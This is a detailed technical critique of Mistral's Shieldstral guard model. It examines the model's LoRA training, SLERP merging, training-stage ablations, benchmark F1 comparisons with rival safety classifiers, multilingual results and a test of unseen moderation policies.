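Mistral trained Shieldstral with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's study of the method, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

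W′ = W + γBA,

where B and A are much smaller matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. B could have 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million. The shared dimension, here 16, is called the rank.

Full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more than running it, but the small addition it trains can hold a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded its capacity.

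Each of Shieldstral's 54.1 million samples has a one-word answer, which carries at most one bit of information, so the size of the dataset is less of a problem for LoRA than it could have been. Thinking Machines makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for whole attempts. Each attempt also provides about one bit, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning in that setting even at rank 1.

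Mistral compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two validation sets. On the one from Aegis 2.0, LoRA had an F1 of 87.1 per cent and full fine-tuning 87.8. On the other, which Mistral generated to test fine distinctions between policies, LoRA scored 84.4 and full fine-tuning 83.9. Calvi and colleagues concluded that there was no significant difference and chose LoRA because it needed fewer computing resources.

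They report a single figure for each method, so the difference could be partly chance. They also leave out the rank and the learning rates, which control how much the parameters change at each step. Learning rates can decide such a comparison, as Alderete and colleagues found when they trained small prompt-safety classifiers with 400 million parameters. Full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate at conventional learning rates, but the gap disappeared once they tuned the rates for both methods in the same way. They tuned the rates only for an encoder, a type of model that reads text but doesn't generate it, and not for the generating type that Shieldstral belongs to.

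The experiment by Alderete and colleagues also suggests a way to improve a single-token classifier. They trained some models to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict. With LoRA, this raised accuracy on familiar data by 4 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the models wrongly flagged fell from 66 to 29 per cent. Since the verdict comes first, an operator could stop the model after one token and keep the improvement without extra computation when classifying. Mistral trained Shieldstral on the verdict alone and doesn't report trying this.

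### Merging three models

The released model is a blend of three checkpoints, or saved versions of a model:

- A checkpoint trained on the public and generated data has a weight of 0.6.
- A checkpoint trained on the public data alone has a weight of 0.3.
- Ministral-3B-Instruct, Mistral's general-purpose model trained to follow instructions, has a weight of 0.1.

Mistral merged three checkpoints to keep the fine distinctions learned from the generated data without losing accuracy on standard benchmarks, where the checkpoint trained only on public data did slightly better. Merging combines their parameters into one model, which costs no more to run than any of the three.

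The simplest method would be a weighted average. Mistral used spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which treats each set of parameters as an arrow pointing in some direction. The average of two arrows of equal length is shorter than either, unless they point the same way. SLERP rotates one arrow towards the other and keeps the length. For parameters θ_a and θ_b, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Querit-Reranker*, give the formula as

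slerp(θ_a, θ_b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_b,

where Ω is the angle between the arrows and t runs from 0 (all θ_a) to 1 (all θ_b). If the arrows are at right angles and t is 0.5, each gets a coefficient of 0.71, and the result has the same length as the originals. A plain average would be 29 per cent shorter.

When the angle is small, the two coefficients are almost exactly 1 − t and t, so SLERP gives nearly the same result as a weighted average. Shieldstral's three components all come from the same base model, so the angles between them are probably small. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on models that rank search results, SLERP scored 61.4 and a weighted average 60.9, with slightly different weights for the components. The choice of SLERP over a weighted average is therefore unlikely to explain much of Shieldstral's performance.

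SLERP combines only two models at a time, so to merge three, Mistral had to merge two first and then add the third. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, warn that the result may depend on the order. Calvi and colleagues say they merged the models in pairs but don't give the order.

Under Zhong and colleagues' rule for merging several models, t depends on the order in which they are merged. At each step, t is the new model's weight divided by the total weight so far, including the new model. If Mistral merged the two fine-tuned checkpoints first, t would be 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, and then 0.1 for the instruct model. If it merged the public-data checkpoint with the instruct model first, t would be 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, and then 0.6 for the other fine-tuned checkpoint.

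With ordinary averages, both routes give coefficients of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With SLERP and three arrows at right angles, the instruct model's coefficient would be 0.16 by the first route and 0.22 by the second. The real difference should be much smaller because SLERP is close to an average here, but reproducing the merge exactly would still require knowing the order.

### What each stage added

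Mistral used the generated validation set to measure how much each stage contributed. The set's categories come from the separate test tree, so none of the models had trained on these exact policies. The negatives are harmful texts that fall under a sibling category, so a model can't do well just by recognising harm. The figures are percentages.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
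| Base model before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| Trained on public data only | 61.1 | 46.0 | 90.8 | 62.7 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 84.4 | 95.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Final merge of three models | 88.7 | 85.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 |

The base model never answered "yes", so it found no violations. Training on public data raised F1 to 61.1, which Calvi and colleagues present as evidence that their method generalises to unseen policies. Adding the generated data raised F1 by another 23.3 points and merging added 4.3 more, so the generated data seems to matter far more than the merge.

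F1 gives a misleading picture here because violations are so common in the validation set. The base model answered "no" to everything and was right 37.8 per cent of the time, so the correct answer must have been "yes" for the other 62.2 per cent. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have a precision of 62.2 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.622 × 1 / (0.622 + 1) = 0.767,

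or 76.7 per cent. The accuracy, precision and recall of the other models imply a slightly higher share of violations, about 64 per cent, which would raise this baseline to about 78. Mistral doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Either way, the model trained on public data scored more than 15 points below a program that doesn't read the content. The model had still learned something, since its "yes" answers were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the program. But it missed more than half of the violations, which lowers F1 sharply when violations are common.

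Much of this difference could have come from where Mistral set the threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by calling everything positive, and that the best threshold for calibrated scores is half the best achievable F1, so it can never be above 0.5. Mistral could have raised the public-data model's F1 from 61.1 to 76.7 by setting its threshold to zero, though the resulting classifier would have been useless in practice because it would flag everything. Calvi and colleagues credit the generated data with a gain of 23.3 points, but this change in threshold alone would have produced all but 7.7 of them.

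Adding the generated data raised the false-positive rate from about 8 per cent, for the model trained only on public data, to about 50 per cent. The final merge has a rate of about 12 per cent. These rates can be calculated from precision and recall. Of every 1,000 validation samples, 622 are violations and 378 are not. The model trained on both kinds of data has a recall of 95.0 per cent, so it correctly flags 591 violations. Its precision is 75.9 per cent, so it flags about 779 samples in total. The other 188 flags are wrong, which is about half of the 378 samples that are not violations.

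The generated data therefore made the model much more likely to answer "yes", including to questions about the wrong sibling. The surplus of "yes" samples from the category tree may be one reason. The average of recall and the share of "no" cases answered correctly was about 69 per cent for the public-data model, about 73 for the model with generated data and about 87 for the final merge. Always answering "yes" would score 50. Merging raised this average more than three times as much as the generated data did.

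Still, the merge couldn't have worked this well without the generated data. Merging the public-data model with only the instruct model gave an F1 of 65.3. Merging the generated-data checkpoint with the instruct model gave 84.6, but precision was only 75.9. When Mistral merged all three models, precision rose to 92.0, higher than for either fine-tuned checkpoint alone, so the merge did more than find a compromise between a model that flags less and one that flags more.

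Merging also lowered recall from 95.0 to 85.7 per cent, so the model missed 14 per cent of violations instead of 5. An operator looking for rare but serious content might have preferred the unmerged checkpoint, or might use a lower threshold with the released model.

The instruct model contributed less. Adding it at a weight of 0.1 raised F1 by 4.2 points for the public-data checkpoint but only 0.2 for the one with generated data. A general-purpose model could plausibly help, since Qwen3-4B followed changes to a policy better than DynaGuard did in Li and colleagues' test. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same Ministral family, not trained as a classifier, wrongly flagged only 2 to 3 per cent of suspicious-looking harmless prompts, against 27 to 66 per cent for the much smaller trained classifiers. But Mistral didn't report results for merging the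 two fine-tuned checkpoints without the instruct model, so the instruct model's contribution to the final result is unknown.

On Aegis 2.0, the public-data checkpoint had an F1 of 88.5, the checkpoint with generated data had 87.1, and the final merge had 88.0. Mistral's evidence that the merge recovered the lost performance is weak, because the 0.9-point gain is about the same size as the standard error Alderete and colleagues estimated for one model's accuracy on 1,709 Aegis test prompts.

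The larger gains on the generated validation set may also be partly due to writing style. Mistral produced this set with the same language models that wrote the generated training data, which gives an advantage to any checkpoint trained on that data. The final test set, on which the merged model scored 91.3 per cent, came from different language models.

Mistral also didn't test whether the sibling questions themselves made the difference. The generated data added 4.4 million samples, finer categories and a new style of text at once. To separate these effects, Mistral could have trained another checkpoint on the same rewritten texts, with negatives from unrelated categories instead of siblings.

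## Does it match text classifiers seven times its size?

Calvi and colleagues compared the finished model with nine others on 13 text benchmarks. Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the largest model in the test, both had an average F1 of 84.9 per cent. The Decoder reports averages of 84.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B, 83.3 for Nemotron 3.5 and 69.1 for Llama Guard 4. ShieldGemma had the lowest average, 54.7.

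In its announcement, Mistral says both that Shieldstral matches models up to seven times its size and that it outperforms them. The claim about size depends on a tie with gpt-oss-safeguard, the only rival nearly that large. The next largest, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters, three to four times as many as Shieldstral.

### What the benchmarks contain

Some benchmarks label both prompts and responses. Mistral scores the two separately and calls each set a split, so the 13 benchmarks give 18 splits. Seven cover English prompts, seven cover English responses and four are multilingual. These are the main benchmarks:

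- WildGuardTest has 1,725 prompts with responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, a study that tested several of the same guard models, put 796 of its examples in their set of adversarial attacks.
- ToxicChat has 2,853 messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot.
- OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 texts that OpenAI labelled under its own policy and released in 2022.
- HarmBench has 239 harmful prompts and a separate set of 602 responses.
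- BeaverTails has 3,021 responses, which human annotators labelled under 14 categories of harm.
- Aegis 2.0, from NVIDIA, has 1,928 samples with labels for prompts and responses.
- PolyGuard has 29,240 samples in 17 languages, and RTP-LX, a test of toxicity, has 42,239 in 28 languages.

Mistral's averages appear to give every split equal weight. The model card has Qwen3Guard's scores for 15 splits, and Liu and colleagues measured the same model on the other three. The unweighted average of all 18 scores is 83.95, which agrees with Mistral's 84.0. SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts, therefore counts as much as a multilingual split with tens of thousands of samples. PolyGuard and RTP-LX contain 82 per cent of the samples but supply four of the 18 scores.

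F1 is also a weak measure on some splits. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so the scores there don't measure false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would score 100. Shieldstral missed three of the 239 prompts, for a score of 99.4, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 25, for a score of 94.5.

### The scores

Mistral's model card gives F1 scores for 15 of the 18 splits, in per cent:

| Split | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
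|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English prompts** | | | | | |
| WildGuardTest | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| ToxicChat | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 71.5 |
| HarmBench | 99.4 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 96.1 | 97.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| **English responses** | | | | | |
| WildGuardTest | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
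| HarmBench | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| BeaverTails | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| XSTest | 93.5 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3GuardTest | 82.9 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 80.0 | 60.6 |
| **Multilingual** | | | | | |
| PolyGuard prompts | 84.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 62.1 |
| PolyGuard responses | 78.3 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |
| RTP-LX prompts | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 86.1 | 43.9 |
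| RTP-LX completions | 93.5 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 66.5 |

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard have different strengths. These averages are calculations from the card:

| Group | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (5 splits) | 87.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| English responses (6 splits) | 86.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Multilingual (4 splits) | 81.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 84.5 |
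| All 15 splits | 85.5 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 83.3 |

Shieldstral's lead on English prompts comes mostly from HarmBench and ToxicChat, though HiveTraceLab, an outside tester, measured lower ToxicChat scores for the model. Shieldstral leads on English responses only because of the Aegis 2.0 response set, where it scored 12 points more than gpt-oss-safeguard. Without that set, gpt-oss-safeguard would lead on responses and would also lead overall, by 85.9 to 85.3.

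gpt-oss-safeguard also benefits from one unusual result. It beat Shieldstral by 13.6 points on the RTP-LX prompts, and removing only that split would put Shieldstral ahead, 86.5 to 85.3. With both splits removed, Shieldstral averages 86.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard averages 86.1.

On nine of the 15 splits, the two models are less than 2 points apart. Mistral gives no margins of error, but on a benchmark the size of WildGuardTest, an accuracy of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so many of these small differences could be chance. It is fair to call the models tied on average, but the splits that resemble an operator's product are a better guide for that operator. The card's results slightly favour Shieldstral for a chatbot with mostly English-speaking users, but they favour gpt-oss-safeguard or Nemotron 3.5 for a multilingual one.

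The card leaves out three splits: the prompts from the original Aegis dataset, SimpleSafetyTests, and the responses from SafeRLHF. Since the two models tie across all 18 splits, gpt-oss-safeguard must do slightly better on these three, averaging roughly 83 to Shieldstral's 82.

### Languages other than English

Mistral also combined the PolyGuard and RTP-LX results and broke them down by language. The differences are largest for prompts. PolyGuard-Qwen, in the last column, is a 7-billion-parameter guard model from the team that built the PolyGuard benchmark.

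| Language of the prompt | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Nemotron 3.5 | PolyGuard-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 86.8 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| French | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Chinese | 83.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Korean | 81.2 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 86.1 |
| Arabic | 77.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| Languages not listed separately | 68.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |

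In English, Shieldstral ties with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, for the highest score. In every other language Mistral reports scores for, gpt-oss-safeguard does better on prompts. The gap is under a point in Spanish, French and Italian, but 6 points in Arabic and 23 in Indonesian. Arabic is one of the twelve languages Mistral lists for Shieldstral, but Indonesian isn't.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between models in the same language. RTP-LX covers 28 languages and PolyGuard covers 17, so at least 11 languages appear only in RTP-LX. Shieldstral does much worse on RTP-LX prompts than on PolyGuard prompts, so part of the difference between English and Indonesian may come from the benchmarks.

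Shieldstral's scores for responses vary much less by language, from 82.8 to 94.1, and are always within 2 points of gpt-oss-safeguard's. Its highest score is in Indonesian, so an inability to read Indonesian can't fully explain the 55.5 for prompts. Calvi and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in Arabic, Indonesian and languages with little training data, but don't explain why it affects prompts and not responses.

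An operator with many Indonesian users could check responses with Shieldstral and use another model for prompts. In Arabic, a lower threshold might help if the model is missing violations, but Mistral publishes only F1 for each language, which doesn't show whether the model misses too many violations or flags too much acceptable content.

### Detecting refusals

Mistral tested refusal detection on three benchmarks:

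| Benchmark | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 90.3 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| XSTest | 94.6 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| PolyGuard | 89.5 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 89.6 |

Shieldstral does about as well as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which are both around twice its size, but gpt-oss-safeguard, the one model seven times its size, leads on all three benchmarks by an average of 2.2 points. gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher than Shieldstral on refusal detection and policy adaptability, which Mistral's announcement lists among the areas where Shieldstral matches or outperforms models up to seven times its size.

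### How much larger is gpt-oss-safeguard?

The seven-times figure is based on total parameters, but gpt-oss-safeguard uses only some of its parameters at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b, the general-purpose model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make the classifier. Each layer has 32 experts and the router chooses four, so the model uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for any one token. The classifier's own page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, gives almost the same figures, 21 billion in total and 3.6 billion active.

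Shieldstral has no experts to choose between, so it uses all of its language model's parameters for every token. Mistral gives both 3 billion and 3.8 billion as the total. The two models therefore need about the same amount of computation per token.

The total parameter count does matter for memory, because the computer has to store every expert, including those the router doesn't choose. But OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss-20b's parameters to 4.25 bits each, so the model takes up 12.8 GiB. At the 16 bits per parameter that Mistral uses, Shieldstral's 3.8 billion parameters take up about 7.1 GiB. gpt-oss-safeguard therefore takes up less than twice as much memory, and both companies advertise their models as fitting on a GPU with 16 GB.

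Shieldstral's main efficiency advantage is that it answers in one token. A language model can read all the tokens of a request in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. If a request is 500 tokens long and gpt-oss-safeguard writes 300 tokens of reasoning and verdict, it processes 800 tokens against Shieldstral's 501, which is only about 60 per cent more computation. But it has to produce those 300 tokens in sequence, so the user waits much longer.

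Liu and colleagues' measurements of other guard models show that the length of the answer can affect speed more than the number of parameters. GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons before its verdict, wrote an average of 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds per input. A comparison model of the same size that skipped the reasoning took 68 milliseconds. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, which gives its verdict first and explains it only if asked, took 34 milliseconds to reach a verdict. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 took 62 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard-4B, which is half the size of YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B but writes about 12 tokens, took 54 milliseconds.

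Mistral ran gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning effort. OpenAI found that longer reasoning usually makes the underlying gpt-oss models more accurate, but takes a relatively large amount of extra time and computing. Mistral didn't test the low and medium settings, so its results don't show how much accuracy an operator would lose by shortening the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models need so much time and computing that they are hard to use on all of a platform's content. For its own products, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model should examine. Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total computing in some recent launches. An operator could combine the two models from Mistral's test in the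 same way, with Shieldstral screening all the text and gpt-oss-safeguard examining what Shieldstral flags.

### Are larger guard models more accurate?

The evidence suggests that size improves guard models only a little, which makes a tie with a much larger model less impressive. OpenAI also tested a 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 79.3 on ToxicChat and 82.9 on OpenAI Moderation. The 20-billion version scored 79.9 and 82.9.

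In other model families, larger models score slightly higher. Liu and colleagues averaged each model's F1 scores for judging prompts, judging responses and detecting refusals. In loose mode, which counts "controversial" content as safe, Qwen3Guard scored 83.0 with 0.6 billion parameters and 84.5 with either 4 or 8 billion. GuardReasoner scored 81.7 with 1 billion and 84.0 with 8 billion.

*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) also describes a small guard model. With 4 billion parameters, it came within one F1 point of the best open guard model tested and flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

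The widest comparison is by Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, who tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English samples. The models ranged from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, and Shieldstral wasn't among them. Some of the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0 | 68.8 | 75.6 |
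| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6 | 76.1 | 69.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3 | 78.5 | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9 | 80.7 | 38.0 |

The correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.48, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about half the time if the two were unrelated. Harsh and colleagues call the relationship inverse, although 0.21 is slightly positive. With only 14 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the study doesn't rule out a fairly strong benefit from size. The models also differ in training data and design, which vary less in the comparisons within a family.

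Gpt-oss-safeguard performed very differently in Mistral's study and in Harsh and colleagues', averaging 84.9 in one and scoring 38.0 in the other. The labels may be one reason. About 85 per cent of Harsh and colleagues' samples, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text labelled by Perspective API, an automated tool for moderating comments. The researchers counted text as unsafe if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5. A model applying a written policy may reasonably classify many of those samples differently. The two studies also gave the model different policies.

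High F1 scores were easy to get on this dataset because 54.7 per cent of the samples were unsafe. A program that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 70.7, higher than eight of the 14 models. The study gives stronger evidence that a guard model's score depends on the test than it does that large guard models are bad.

### Were the rivals tested fairly?

Mistral's figures for gpt-oss-safeguard look fair where they overlap with OpenAI's. Mistral measured 79.8 on ToxicChat, where OpenAI reported 79.9, and 84.0 on OpenAI Moderation, where OpenAI reported 82.9.

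The comparison puts models with a fixed taxonomy at a disadvantage, because each benchmark defines unsafe content differently and these models always apply their own definition. If a benchmark counts crude jokes as toxic and a guard model's taxonomy allows them, the model loses points even when it follows its taxonomy. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving several guard models out of its main comparison because their categories don't match the scheme used for its tests.

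An operator who needs to apply a benchmark's definition still has good reason to prefer the model with the higher score. But Llama Guard 4's average of 69.1 doesn't show that it applies its own categories badly.

Shieldstral's instructions may also have given it an advantage. In training, Mistral matched the strictness of the Instruct field to each dataset. Calvi and colleagues don't publish the instructions and questions they used for each benchmark. If they matched strictness to the benchmarks in the same way, Shieldstral received a hint about how strict each one was.

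Qwen3Guard has a strictness setting too, but Mistral averaged its strict and loose scores instead of choosing one. The two scores differ widely on some benchmarks. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured 68.5 in strict mode and 82.7 in loose mode, which average to the 75.6 that Mistral reports. Qwen3Guard is 8.5 points behind Shieldstral with the averaged score, but would be 1.4 points behind with the loose score.

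Eight splits appear both on Mistral's model card and in Liu and colleagues' results. Shieldstral averages 87.4 on them, and Qwen3Guard's average depends on how one chooses its mode:

| How Qwen3Guard's mode is chosen | Average F1 on the eight splits |
|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 84.0 |
| Mistral's average of both modes | 85.4 |
| Loose throughout | 86.8 |
| The better mode for each split | 87.6 |

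Choosing the better mode after seeing the results favors Qwen3Guard, but an operator with some labelled examples could choose similarly. Loose mode isn't always better. On the original Aegis prompts, which aren't among the eight, strict mode scored 91.6 and loose mode 76.2. Averaging the two modes assumes the operator doesn't know which one suits the product, whereas Shieldstral's operator can describe the product in the Instruct field.

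The hardest problem to assess is the training data. Mistral states that it kept all the evaluation samples out of the training data, but many safety benchmarks are the test portion of a larger dataset. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their models on the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, then tested them on the test portions. A model trained this way learns each dataset's style and its annotators' habits, which helps on the benchmark but may not help on an operator's own content.

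Without a list of Shieldstral's public training datasets, readers can't tell how many of the 18 splits have this problem. Several rivals may have benefited too, including WildGuard on WildGuardTest and Qwen3Guard on Qwen3GuardTest. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that some developers don't release their training examples, so it's impossible to audit every guard model in the same way.

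This uncertainty matters most for the Aegis 2.0 responses, the split that keeps Shieldstral level with gpt-oss-safeguard. Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5 all scored between 84.9 and 87.2 there, while gpt-oss-safeguard scored 75.2. If the three smaller models trained on Aegis data, they could have learned how the dataset was labelled, while gpt-oss-safeguard had to rely on whatever policy Mistral wrote for it. The test samples were held out, but they may not be fully separate from the training data, because Alderete and colleagues found overlap between the training and test portions of Aegis 2.0.

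## Does it follow policies it was not trained on?

Public safety benchmarks mostly contain familiar kinds of harm, and some may share sources with Shieldstral's training data. Mistral therefore built its own test of how well a classifier applies new policies. Shieldstral's F1 on this test is 91.3 per cent, slightly below Nemotron 3.5's 91.8. The highest score is 94.1, from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

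### One question, two harmful texts

The test uses a tree of harms with 12 top-level categories, 26 middle categories and 52 leaf categories. Each middle category has two leaves. "Direct Violence", for example, divides into "Physical Violence" and "Kidnapping". According to *Shieldstral*, Mistral's researchers wrote one question by hand for each of the 90 categories and kept its wording fixed, apart from a separate version for chatbot responses.

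A language model then wrote pairs of texts for each question. In one example, it took a harmless text asking whether people can control gravity with their minds and rewrote it twice, once to describe someone deliberately hurting another person and once to describe a kidnapping. Both versions are harmful, but only the first should get a "yes" when the question is about physical violence. Mistral's training pairs instead combine one text with two questions.

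A classifier that only detects harm can't tell the two versions apart. If it flags all 200 texts in 100 of these pairs, it catches all 100 violations but raises 100 false alarms, so its recall is 100 per cent, its precision is 50 per cent and its F1 is 66.7. If it flags only 80 per cent of each version, its F1 falls to 61.5. WildGuard, which doesn't accept a policy, scored 55.7 on physical violence and 63.8 on kidnapping, while Shieldstral scored 87.8 and 83.0.

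### Separating the test from the training data

Mistral designed the test tree from scratch so that Shieldstral couldn't do well just by remembering its training categories. The test tree divides many subjects differently from the training tree. Its categories for sexual content depend on consent rather than on how explicit the material is, and it has four leaves for hate and harassment, compared with 15 in the training tree.

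Mistral also used different language models and different harmless starting texts than it had used for the training data. A separate model checked each sample and discarded it if the label was wrong or the fixed question couldn't be answered from the text.

Shieldstral scored higher on this test than on the validation set (88.7), whose texts came from the same models as its training data. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign in the scores that Shieldstral depends on a familiar writing style.

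### Strong and weak categories

The overall scores hide large differences between categories. These are some of the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Category | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Nemotron 3.5 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 96.9 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 99.0 |
| Hate speech | 94.6 | 90.1 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| Erotic content | 94.2 | 96.4 | 65.3 | 39.2 |
| Group attacks (middle category) | 93.9 | 65.0 | 94.2 | 67.3 |
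| Bullying | 90.3 | 74.7 | 95.7 | 92.2 |
| Physical violence | 87.8 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Kidnapping | 83.0 | 94.3 | 88.8 | 95.5 |
| Mass violence (middle category) | 72.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 37.4 |

Shieldstral is the weakest of these four models on both physical violence and kidnapping, the pair that Mistral uses to illustrate the test. The boundary between the two is somewhat unclear, since the question in the example is about "any form of deliberate physical harm", which could reasonably include a kidnapping by force. But unclear labels probably don't explain most of Shieldstral's mistakes, because gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma both scored above 94 on kidnapping.

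Mass violence was difficult for all four models. The category has two subcategories, genocide and violent threats, and Shieldstral scored above 90 on each separately. A threat against one person isn't mass violence in the ordinary sense, so a model could lose points by applying the policy literally.

ShieldGemma beats Shieldstral in several of these categories, even though it had the lowest average on the public text benchmarks. The two models use much the same yes-or-no format, which may account for some of the adaptability of both. However, ShieldGemma is much less consistent, scoring 52.8 on child grooming, where Shieldstral scored 88.5.

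gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 both reasoned before answering in this test. Calvi and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-safeguard's lead to its reasoning, its size and the separate policy prompt it received for each category. If each model's false alarms and missed violations were equally common, gpt-oss-safeguard missed about 6 per cent of violations and Shieldstral about 9. Shieldstral came within half a point of Nemotron 3.5, which is about the same size, without writing any reasoning.

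Some results suggest that the "yes" and "no" texts are unbalanced. WildGuard scored 88.9 on hacking, and an older NVIDIA model, Nemotron-8B, scored 98.2 on bullying, 8 points above Shieldstral. Mistral classes both models as non-adaptive, but a model that ignores the question could score this well if the checking model had discarded many more "no" texts than "yes" texts. One middle category, crimes against physical property, has only one test sample, so Mistral left out its scores.

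If "yes" is the correct answer as often in the test set as in the validation set, a program that always answers "yes" would have an F1 of about 77. Shieldstral's 91.3 is well above that, but by less than a reader might assume from the score alone.

### How new are the policies?

Calvi and colleagues say that no leaf category in the test exactly matches one in the training tree, and that 10 of the 12 top-level categories have loose counterparts there. But their own comparison places drug crimes, property crime and cybercrime under the training tree's category for criminal activity, so none of the 12 areas was completely absent from training.

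Some narrower categories are also similar. The training tree has "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", while the test tree has "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction). Hate speech appears in both trees. Mistral's published training examples include a question about physical violence, so even the policy in its main test example resembles one used in training.

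The test is better evidence that Shieldstral can handle known harms divided into different categories than that it can apply an entirely new kind of rule. For example, a gaming forum might want to find posts about cheating, but the test has no category like this. An operator with such a rule would need to test Shieldstral on posts from its own platform.

Mistral's generated texts may also be easier to tell apart than real content. Mistral instructed the language model not to use any terms related to physical violence when writing about kidnapping, but real accounts of kidnappings often mention violence. A classifier could get many of the generated pairs right by recognising the main topic, without checking whether the text meets a rule's conditions.

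Every text in Mistral's test is harmful in some way, so the scores don't show how often Shieldstral wrongly flags acceptable content. A news report about an assault and a message encouraging one have the same topic, but most operators would want to treat them differently. Shieldstral could score well and still fail to tell them apart.

The policies are also very short, each a single question. In Mistral's example, the Instruct field only tells the model to check whether the document matches the policy. Operators could list exceptions in this field, but the test doesn't measure whether Shieldstral would apply them.

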